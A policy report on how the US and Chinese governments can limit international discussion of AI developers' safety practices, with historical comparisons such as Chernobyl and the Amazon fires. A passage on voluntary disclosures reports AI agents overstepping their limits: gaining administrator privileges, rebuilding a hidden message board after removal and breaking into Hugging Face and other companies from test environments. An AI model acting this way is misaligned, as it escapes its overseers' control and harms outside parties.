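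Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the nonprofit sued on September 1 for the text of the White House's AI framework, the list of participants and the legal authority behind it. On October 30 the government said it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them as the seven-page framework, a draft of the executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The government's grounds included national security, confidential business information and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

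The executive order required secrecy for the measuring process but not for the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, makes the same distinction in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). He accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests, but sees none to hide how the program works. This distinction is also useful abroad, because a foreign government doesn't need the test questions, which could help an attacker, to ask whether anyone in Washington checks how a developer contains its agents.

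The government can also stop publishing information it used to release. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, had been ordered to stop releasing its findings (*CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd's office, 2026).

American classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. It does not normally cover OpenAI's logs, and the Constitution's protection of free speech would make it hard for the government to stop the company from describing its own accident. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, is broader. It lists science and technology among the subjects that can be secret, and it binds companies as well as officials.

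### Export controls and data laws

A state can also control what leaves its territory. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person anywhere access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company received no details of the security concern and disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

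Users in allied countries lost access without warning, according to a University of Surrey press release. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but under the order's wording it was a foreign person like any other. The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

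The Commerce Department's legal basis was doubtful. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the technology, so Commerce probably stretched the word "release" too far. But handing over model weights probably is a release. The government therefore has firm legal ground for refusing foreign inspectors a copy of a model, and much weaker ground for stopping them from testing it through an ordinary account. Export rules also generally exempt published information, so the government can't use them to stop delegates from discussing a report on OpenAI's website.

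China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. Fines can reach five million yuan, about $700,000. The clause may not apply to a UN panel, which is neither a court nor a law enforcement agency, but separate rules require a security review before a company sends "important data" to anyone abroad. DeepSeek could therefore break the law by sending its incident logs to a UN panel without first asking the Chinese government.

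Foreign pressure has overcome such rules before. For more than a decade, China kept American regulators from inspecting the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing secrecy and later a securities law with a similar approval clause. In a 2020 law, Congress threatened to expel those companies from American stock exchanges. Two years later, China let American inspectors examine the audit files in Hong Kong. The threat worked because the companies badly wanted foreign investors' money. DeepSeek gives away the weights of its main models, so it has less to lose from exclusion.

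### Staying away and withholding money

The UN Charter doesn't require states to attend debates, but staying away can help a state's opponents. In 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council over China's seat when North Korea invaded the South, so it wasn't there to veto the Council's decision to authorize military help for South Korea.

Companies' absence may do more harm. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies had called on governments to act together on AI safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed it. One exception was Altman's appearance at the Security Council two days after that article came out.

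Members have a legal duty to pay the share of the UN's costs that the General Assembly assigns them under Article 17, and under Article 19 a state loses its vote in the Assembly once it owes two years' contributions. The largest contributor can still do a lot of damage by withholding its dues before that happens. When UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, American law required the government to stop paying its dues, which made up 22 percent of the agency's budget, and UNESCO cut programs and staff. UNESCO still adopted a recommendation in November 2021 on the ethics of AI, which asks governments to assess the effects of AI systems. The United States was no longer a member at the time.

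A lack of money hurts inquiries more than debates, because debates cost little. A commission that the Human Rights Council set up in early 2025 to investigate abuses in eastern Congo could not start work for months because the UN was short of cash. An inquiry into a developer's test environments would need computer security specialists, who cost much more than diplomats.

### Narrowing a mandate while others draft it

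A government that expects to lose a vote on creating a body can try to limit what that body may do. The United States did this during the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, although it took part only as an observer. It wanted the treaty to bind public authorities and to cover private companies only if a state chose to include them. Human rights groups and the EU's data protection supervisor objected. The final text lets each party decide whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to companies or to deal with companies through "other appropriate measures", and it exempts national security.

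A state that joins can therefore satisfy the convention without letting anyone outside a developer see its internal safety practices. Negotiators could write a similar exception into any future UN convention on AI, and supporters would have a reason to accept it if they thought it would persuade the host states to join.

This tactic works only while other governments want the host state's agreement. It also restricts discussion in only one body, so governments can still raise the subject elsewhere. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that any member may introduce a resolution in the General Assembly at any time, and the planned review of the Panel and the Global Dialogue could widen their mandates as easily as narrow them.

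### Pressure on governments that regulate

The United States can also use the threat of tariffs to discourage other governments from raising the subject. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets it impose tariffs in response to foreign practices that unfairly burden American business. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered unfair to American firms.

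US immigration law lets the secretary of state keep out foreigners whose presence could harm American foreign policy. In December 2025 the State Department used this power against five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the bloc's law on online content. The department could use the same power against a foreign official who investigates OpenAI.

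Canada gave up a tax, but the EU has kept its online content law. In 2026 European lawmakers agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but left in place its duties on developers of general-purpose models. European companies had asked for a delay too, so it is hard to say how much American pressure contributed. Such pressure is most likely to work on small countries that sell a lot to the United States and have little interest in AI. These countries hold many of the votes that an agenda item would need.

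### Control of entry to UN headquarters

The UN's headquarters is in New York, so the United States decides who can get there in person. A 1947 agreement limits this power by barring American authorities from impeding the travel of members' representatives or people the UN has invited on official business, whatever the relations between the governments concerned. The United States has long claimed an exception for its own security.

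In November 1988 US Secretary of State George Shultz refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who wanted to address the General Assembly in New York. Shultz cited the organization's links to terrorism. The UN's legal counsel replied that the UN Headquarters Agreement obliged the United States to let him in. On December 2 the Assembly voted 154 to 2, with Britain abstaining, to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva. Arafat spoke there on December 13, to a much larger worldwide audience than he would otherwise have had.

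The General Assembly no longer needs to move a debate when the host state refuses a speaker a visa. When the United States refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and his officials in 2025, the Assembly voted 145 to 5, with 6 abstentions, to let him speak by video. A foreign engineer who had witnessed an AI accident could also speak by video. The Human Rights Council meets in Geneva, so its speakers don't need US visas to attend.

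China could more easily stop a witness from traveling abroad. Its law lets the authorities bar citizens from leaving the country if they cite national security, and The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

### Routes around the host state

Outsiders can learn about a developer's practices in six main ways without the host state's help. The table compares what they can learn about testing before release, safeguards on internal models, incident reporting and the protection of model weights.

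| Route | Testing | Internal safeguards | Incidents | Model weights | Can the host state close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Selected results | A lot, after a public failure | What the company admits | Very little | Partly in the US; largely in China |
| US state laws | Published methods and summaries | Published policy | Confidential reports to the state | Policy in outline | Yes, if Congress overrides them |
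| EU AI Act | Documents for the Commission | Little on models never sold | Reports to the Commission | Security measures, in confidence | Not directly |
| Foreign institutes | Detailed results | Some | Those in their own tests | Occasional security details | Largely |
| Incident databases | Very little | What the press reports | Known incidents only | Known thefts only | No |
| Whistleblowers | Possibly a lot | Possibly a lot | Hidden incidents | Weaknesses | Partly, by prosecution |

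### What companies publish by choice

Companies can disclose a lot when they want to. At a security conference in August 2026, OpenAI researchers said that agents in different tests had been leaving one another messages since May. On July 4, changes the agents had made to an internal system caused an outage. OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator privileges. It revoked those privileges, removed the agents' message board and continued training the models. Within days the agents had built another board, and soon afterward they broke into Hugging Face.

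This account, which the Center for AI Safety summarizes, gives about as close a view of internal safeguards as an outsider can get. It shows that OpenAI had a serious warning a week before the breach and did not stop. No government had to force OpenAI to disclose this. Public failures can also prompt other disclosures. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its records and found that several of its models had hacked into companies from supposedly sealed tests. Meta then reported something similar.

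The White House accord of September 2026 could produce more records of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the signatories agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of December 2026 and set minimum internal standards by the end of January. But the auditors report to the company's board, so foreign governments will know only that an audit took place unless the company publishes the findings.

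### American state laws and attempts to override them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers all four practices to some degree. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, manage the dangers of models they use internally, and secure unreleased weights. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

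The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, though a separate category covers models that deceive their developer in ways that show a much greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach in Australia injured no one, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. The reports are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the emergency office will publish yearly summaries without names, so a delegate could learn how many incidents occurred but not which developers they involved.

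New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. New York will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These laws are unlikely to reveal much about DeepSeek because they apply only to very large training runs and, for their main duties, to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

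The federal government has tried repeatedly to remove such laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to drop it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a policy statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute, and that a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

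Congress can override state laws. The original text of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas that matter most to outsiders: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, one of its sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline that would instead let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

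*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and plan more oversight of AI companies. The host state therefore probably won't close this route soon. But the argument continued at a panel on December 1, where the head of a technology trade group still wanted a single national standard and a Republican legislator from Utah defended US states' right to act (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

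### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act gives a foreign authority more legal power over American developers than any other law in force. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking them. Under a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, the suggested deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days after the company learns about it, compared with the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Australia.

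The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. It exempts research and testing before that point, and largely exempts models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The Commission could ask how OpenAI tests and contains a product it sells in Europe, but would struggle to demand records of a research model that OpenAI never released. Officials must also keep what they receive confidential, so they could not simply pass it to the UN.

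The United States cannot repeal European law, but it can threaten tariffs, and it could try to use export controls to block the transfer of weights or sensitive technical data. A company can also keep a model out of Europe, but it then loses the sales there.

### Testing by foreign institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute has had more access to American models than any other foreign public body. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 it was the only non-American government organization with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic has also said that it gave government researchers models at several stages of development, versions it never sold, and internal security information (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From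 UK Pre-Release Testing*). Findings like the institute's show a good deal about what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but much less about how the company runs its own tests.

The institute has no legal right to any of this. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to the institute, although comparable American organizations received it (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026)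 notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The administration needed only a request to do this, not a statute or published order. The institute still had some access, since it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release that same month. A request to go second is also milder than a ban, but a delay can matter as much as a refusal if the company launches the model in the meantime.

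eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain's AI minister has declined to rule out making testing a legal condition of selling a model there. This would give the institute a legal basis for testing models that companies want to sell in Britain. Like the European law, it would leave a gap for models that companies keep to themselves.

DeepSeek is almost the opposite case. Anyone can download its published models and test them without asking China or the company. CAISI tested one in September 2025 and found that agents running on it were on average twelve times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Foreign governments can therefore discuss the safety of DeepSeek's products in some detail, but they know almost nothing about how the company contains its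 unreleased models, and no foreign institute appears to have visited the company to check.

### Incident databases and whistleblowers

An incident database can bring scattered reports together, which helps a delegate show that an accident was not a one-off. One such database is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States. Its entry on the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, with a warning that it does not represent the views of the OECD or its members. No host state has to approve such an entry, but the database can include only what journalists know about. The Medicare breach happened in June, and no database built on press reports could have listed it before September.

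Stokel-Walker reports that Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks the UN is well suited to incident monitoring because it would save each country from building its own system. A UN system would be more useful if companies had to report to it, because a voluntary database would contain the most information about the most honest companies.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has decided to hide, including who ignored a warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said afterward that he had told its board the company was badly unprepared for foreign spies trying to steal its secrets. A report like his concerns the security of model weights, the practice that the other routes reveal least about. Many other insiders have offered opinions without documents. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that the people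 building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning attracted attention, but delegates learned nothing from it about how Anthropic secures a test.

California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't list the UN or foreign governments as recipients. The EU has opened a confidential channel for reports about breaches of the AI Act, but an engineer in San Francisco who used it could still face an American lawsuit over trade secrets, or prosecution if the material was classified. In China, where state secrets and espionage laws are broad and the courts are not independent, a whistleblower at DeepSeek would take a far greater risk.

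### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors also depend on the consent of the state they inspect. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise to conclude agreements that let the IAEA check their nuclear material, but inspectors still cannot force their way in. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors can debate a refusal, and the agency's statute requires the board to report a breach of these agreements to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

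In 1993, the IAEA asked to see two sites in North Korea where it suspected undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. The IAEA's Board looked at satellite photographs from the United States, found in April that North Korea was violating its agreement, and took the matter to the Security Council. In June 2025, the Board also found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, partly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Neither vote got the inspectors the access they wanted.

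Supporters of an IAEA for AI can fairly cite these debates as evidence that a refusal need not end the discussion. But North Korea and Iran had accepted a duty to let inspectors in, so the Board could treat their refusals as violations. The United States and China have accepted no such duty for AI companies. Nuclear work is also harder to hide. Satellites can photograph a nuclear building, and uranium particles can stay on its walls for years. An AI test environment looks like any other rack of servers, and a company can delete its logs.

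Israel offers a closer parallel because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and does not allow inspections of its reactor at Dimona. The IAEA's General Conference, where every member state has a vote, has still discussed Israel's nuclear program repeatedly. In 2009 the conference voted 49 to 45, with 16 abstentions, to call on Israel to join the treaty and open all its nuclear sites to inspection. A similar resolution failed 51 to 46 a year later, after American lobbying. Israel had no legal duty to open Dimona and kept it closed, but it could not stop other governments from debating whether it should open the site.

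## What international discussion achieved when the host country resisted

Other governments have debated Israel's reactor for decades without getting inspectors inside, and the no-effect view would predict the same outcome for AI companies. Five earlier disputes provide a broader test of that prediction. They concerned internet addresses, multinational companies (twice), a Soviet nuclear reactor and the Amazon rainforest. Only Brazil, in the Amazon dispute, relied mainly on sovereignty. The Soviet Union kept quiet, and the United States either argued that outside control would do damage or withheld its agreement. The disputes therefore show how a lack of cooperation affects a discussion, but they don't show whether the domestic-jurisdiction objection is legally valid.

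### Internet names and addresses

Every web address depends on the root zone file, a database of all top-level domains, such as .com and .br. In the early 2000s, a Californian nonprofit called the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinated the system under contract to the US Commerce Department, which had to authorize any change to the file. Other governments objected to depending on one country at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005.

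NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that managed the contract, set out the American government's argument in *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005). The United States would keep its role because the system had to remain stable and secure. According to *Jefferson Rebuffed*, a Harvard Kennedy School report, the United States particularly feared the growing influence of China and similar countries. NTIA also said that dialogue about internet governance should continue in several forums. Kratsios took much the same position on AI twenty years later.

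The UN's Working Group on Internet Governance recommended that no single government should have a pre-eminent role. In September 2005 the European Union proposed a "new cooperation model", which the US government understood as intergovernmental control. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez wrote to Britain, which held the EU presidency, and asked the EU to reconsider. McCarthy (2005), in *Read the letter that won the internet governance battle*, reported that European diplomats privately admitted the letter had affected their position. Hendon, in *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation*, says it had no effect on the negotiators. As the EU's lead negotiator, he was well placed to know, but he also had some reason to deny giving way. Still, the EU did stop pressing for an intergovernmental body.

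Two days before leaders met in Tunis, Hendon concluded that the EU could see no way forward. He then had a colleague draft a text around the phrase "enhanced cooperation", which he chose because no country had used it recently and each could interpret it differently. The American delegation said it could possibly accept the text. So did Brazil, which spoke informally for the countries that wanted intergovernmental control. Negotiators finished the night before the summit opened and have argued about what "enhanced cooperation" means ever since.

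The World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) recognizes that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance, but not in "day-to-day technical and operational matters". It also created the Internet Governance Forum, a regular meeting of governments, companies and civil society with no oversight function. A host state could ask for the same distinction in a text on AI, so that governments would discuss policy on frontier models but the design of a company's test environment would count as an operational matter.

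The American role lasted another eleven years. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its functions but would reject any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organization in charge. The contract expired on October 1, 2016, according to ICANN's *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community* (2016).

It is hard to say how much the discussion contributed. American officials had described their role as temporary since 1998, but George W. Bush's administration made no effort to give it up. dotmagazine's *Internet Governance* (2017) concludes that nobody knows for sure what prompted Barack Obama's administration to act. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency spied on internet users. Aiken and Lang (2014), in *Governing the Net*, think his revelations finally overcame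 years of American resistance.

Years of discussion in a forum without powers may have made the United States less worried about the handover, an effect the forum's American skeptics did not expect. When NTIA announced the handover, it cited the forum's success as evidence of growing support for a system that governments do not run. But the countries that wanted intergovernmental control in 2005 never got it.

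The forum also continued after the dispute, and in December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a document making it permanent, according to the Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20* notes that the document, adopted by consensus, also welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI.

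### A UN code for multinational companies

In December 1972 Chile's president, Salvador Allende, told the General Assembly that ITT, an American telecommunications company, had interfered in his country's politics. Two years later, the UN set up a commission on transnational corporations and a center to support it. The commission began work on a code of conduct in 1976. Sauvant (2014), who worked at the center, recounts this history partly from experience in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*.

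The United States did not resist at first. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said in 1975 that the time had come for standards of conduct for companies and governments. Western officials wanted an agreed code to blunt criticism of their companies and to protect the companies' property from seizure by governments. By 1982 negotiators had agreed on two-thirds of the draft code's 71 provisions, including those on what companies should disclose.

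The remaining provisions included those on how governments should treat foreign investors and how to follow up the code. Western governments worried that even a weak follow-up procedure for a voluntary code would be a "slippery slope" that would turn the commission into a tribunal for judging their companies. Kratsios later expressed the same kind of fear about drift.

In 1990 the Mexican chair, Miguel Marin-Bosch, rewrote the text using wording that British and American delegates had suggested, and their governments still rejected it. In March 1991 the US government told its embassies to "quietly build a consensus against further negotiations", stressing that they should approach officials responsible for investment rather than those who dealt with the UN. In July 1992 delegations concluded that no consensus was possible, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Economic and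 Social Council* (1992). The UN formally ended the talks a year later, seventeen years after they began.

American opposition was only part of the reason. After the debt crisis of 1982, many developing countries wanted foreign investment and lost interest in rules that might discourage it. Meanwhile, rich countries were getting the protection they wanted from bilateral investment treaties, which grew in number from 371 at the end of the 1980s to 1,862 a decade later. Something similar could happen to a slow negotiation on AI if governments that now worry about American models end up competing for American data centers.

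The talks did produce results elsewhere. In 1976 the OECD countries adopted voluntary guidelines for multinational companies, partly to prepare a common position for the UN negotiations, and they still use an updated version. Sten Niklasson, who chaired the UN working group, thinks that international attention also led some companies to regulate themselves, though he accepts that the causal link will remain unclear. Clarke Ellis, who led the American delegation from 1984 to 1987, thought each side had learned about the other's concerns from the discussions. Both men had spent years on a negotiation that failed, so they had some reason to look for benefits.

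The World Health Organization's code on marketing breast-milk substitutes provides better evidence. Members adopted it in 1981 by 118 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, and the United States cast the only vote against. Although the code is a recommendation, more than 140 countries have since written at least part of it into national law, and American companies that sell formula there have to comply. The code therefore had a considerable effect without American support. But those countries could enforce it because companies were selling a product on their territory, whereas an unreleased AI model is not on sale anywhere.

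### The treaty talks on business and human rights

Supporters of binding rules for companies tried again in the Human Rights Council. Gonzalez Correa's *How multinational companies keep avoiding the threat of regulation* names Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, South Africa and Venezuela as the states that proposed a treaty. In June 2014 the Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start talks. The United States, Japan and every EU member on the Council voted against, while China and Russia voted in favor.

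American diplomats argued that a treaty would undercut the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework that the Council had endorsed three years earlier. They said the United States would not take part and encouraged others to stay away. The talks started in 2015 without the United States.

Twelve years after the vote, there is still no treaty. CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) counts 63 participating states in October 2025 and reports significant progress, but CIDSE is a network of Catholic development organizations that campaigns for the treaty. Only 35 states attended a consultation in May 2026, according to Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations*. The October 2026 session produced only a new timetable, with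 the next draft due in February, according to *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft* in the German newspaper taz.

The United States is no longer the main obstacle. taz reports that the EU, Britain and Brazil want the treaty to cover all companies, while China, South Africa and the Gulf states want it to cover only those that operate across borders. According to the newspaper, China and the Gulf states take this position to protect their state-owned companies. Governments also disagree about whether victims may sue in the country where a company has its headquarters. If the United States ever joined such a treaty, that clause could decide whether people in Australia harmed by an OpenAI agent had a right to sue in California.

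The voluntary principles have achieved more so far. taz credits them with prompting national laws that make companies look for human rights abuses in their supply chains, such as Germany's law of 2021. But only 10 percent of large companies publicly commit to providing remedies for harm they cause, compared with about 70 percent that commit to responsible conduct, according to OECD figures that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited in November 2026. ABC Color's *Alto comisionado de la ONU reclama que se obligue a empresas* (2026) reports that he called for a binding instrument and asked the leading AI companies to build human rights into how they govern their technology.

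### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of April 28, radioactive material on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometers away. The Swedes found no leak at their own plants, and the wind direction and mix of radioactive particles pointed to a reactor in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats they knew of no accident, but that evening the state news agency admitted one in a few sentences.

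Other governments discussed the Chernobyl disaster without waiting for Soviet consent. A week later, the G7 leaders met in Tokyo and publicly urged the Soviet Union to provide the information it had withheld. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, accused Western governments of exploiting the disaster, but in the same speech he proposed an international system of prompt warnings about nuclear accidents. He had already let Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, fly over the wrecked reactor.

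In late August the chemist Valery Legasov led a Soviet delegation to Vienna, where he spent about five hours explaining the accident to several hundred foreign experts and impressed them with his openness. But the Soviet report put most of the blame on the plant's operators and said little about a dangerous flaw in the control rods that Soviet specialists already knew about. An IAEA advisory group largely accepted the Soviet account that year and did not revise its conclusions until 1992. When a host state supplies the evidence, it can leave foreign experts much better informed but still mislead them.

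On September 26, five months after the explosion, IAEA members adopted two conventions. One requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could have significant radiological effects across a border, and the other covers emergency assistance. The notification convention entered into force a month later. The drafters worked this fast partly because IAEA experts had recently written voluntary guidelines on both subjects. Neither convention sets rules for operating a reactor or gives anyone a right to inspect one, and states did not agree on a general treaty on nuclear safety until 1994.

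The Soviet government cooperated because it could no longer hide the accident and secrecy was increasingly harming its interests. Other countries were measuring fallout on their own soil, and in May the European Community suspended imports of fresh food from much of Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union also planned to build more reactors, and Gorbachev wanted arms control agreements, which required other governments to believe him. Countries with nuclear industries had reason to welcome a Soviet explanation, since an accident caused by Soviet operators or a Soviet design cast less doubt on their own plants. The Soviet state owned the reactor, so it did not depend on a private company for information about the accident.

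### The Amazon fires of 2019

By late August 2019, Brazil's space research institute had detected over 80 percent more fires in the country than by the same point in 2018. Many of the fires in the Amazon were on land that farmers and ranchers were clearing. On August 22 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called the fires an international crisis and said the G7 should discuss them at its summit in Biarritz that weekend. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, replied that discussing the Amazon without the countries of the region showed a colonialist mentality.

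Brazil could not stop the G7's discussion because it is not a member. China is not a member either, so it would be unable to stop the group from discussing DeepSeek today.

The G7 leaders did not mention the Amazon in their one-page declaration, but Macron announced an offer of about $20 million, mainly for firefighting aircraft. Brazil turned it down, and Bolsonaro said he would consider it only if Macron retracted his remarks about him. Bolsonaro had authorized the army to fight the fires the day before the summit opened, and a few days after the summit he banned most burning for 60 days. The Amazon had fewer fires in September than in August, though September usually has more.

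The threat to trade probably mattered more than the debate. Macron had said he would oppose the EU's trade agreement with Mercosur, the South American bloc that includes Brazil, and Finland had raised the possibility of banning Brazilian beef. Brazilian farm exporters feared a boycott. Norway and Germany had already suspended payments for protecting the forest.

The effect did not last. Annual deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon kept rising until 2021, when it reached its highest level in fifteen years. It fell sharply after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had promised to protect the forest, replaced Bolsonaro in 2023. Foreign pressure had produced a quick response to the visible fires, but lasting policy change required a Brazilian election.

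### When discussion had an effect

The table compares these disputes with the position of AI developers at the end of 2026.

| Dispute | Visible harm abroad | Outsiders' means of detection | Host state's interest in reassurance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | Little; mainly fear of misuse | Good; the American role was public | Low in 2005, higher after Snowden | A forum in a year; US role ended 11 years after Tunis |
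| UN code | Yes, notably in Chile | Partial; journalists and a US Senate inquiry | Some in 1975, little by 1991 | No code after 17 years; other guidelines from 1976 |
| Human rights treaty | Yes, in many countries | Good for major abuses | Low | No treaty after 12 years |
| Chernobyl | Yes, within days | Very good | High | Two conventions in five months |
| Amazon fires | Smoke nearby; slow harm to the climate | Very good; satellites | Moderate, because of exports | Emergency measures in days; clearing continued |
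| AI developers | Limited so far | Partial | Clearer for companies than for governments | A UN brief in ten weeks; no treaty |

Visible harm and good detection alone were not enough. In 2013 a building full of garment factories collapsed in Bangladesh and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. People around the world saw the pictures, yet most of the brands' home countries voted against treaty talks a year later. Chernobyl differed partly because the Soviet Union needed foreigners to believe it, and partly because the harm reached rich countries that could restrict Soviet trade.

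The harm from AI developers' failures has so far been modest, so a government that wants a debate has to argue largely from what a more capable agent might do next time. The host state can dismiss that as speculation, which would be much harder to do if an agent had already shut down hospitals in several countries.

Outsiders are also worse at detecting AI accidents than nuclear ones. Swedish scientists traced the Chernobyl fallout to the Soviet Union within hours, but neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia traced its intruder to OpenAI without OpenAI's help. Governments have no network of instruments to detect an escaped agent and show where it came from. Victims can compare records only if they know about the intrusions.

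The host states' interest in reassuring other countries is harder to judge. The American government has promoted exports of American AI since 2025, and ministries and hospitals abroad will be reluctant to buy systems from companies whose agents break into government websites. OpenAI had enough at stake in Australia to apologize. But the administration has not acted as if it needs foreigners' trust, and few buyers have a better alternative. China also wants other countries to adopt its models, but people who download a DeepSeek model can run it on their own computers, so they have less reason to care how the company contains its unreleased models.

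Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. Chernobyl had all three, so it can't be used to separate their effects. The United States was the main resisting state, or one of them, in three of the five disputes, and its position in one probably influenced the others. Famous disputes are also a biased sample, because those that a host state ended quickly and privately tend to be forgotten. The reasoning about reassurance becomes circular if a government's cooperation is the only evidence that it needed to reassure others. The Soviet case is fairly safe from this problem because the European food ban came months before the Vienna meeting.

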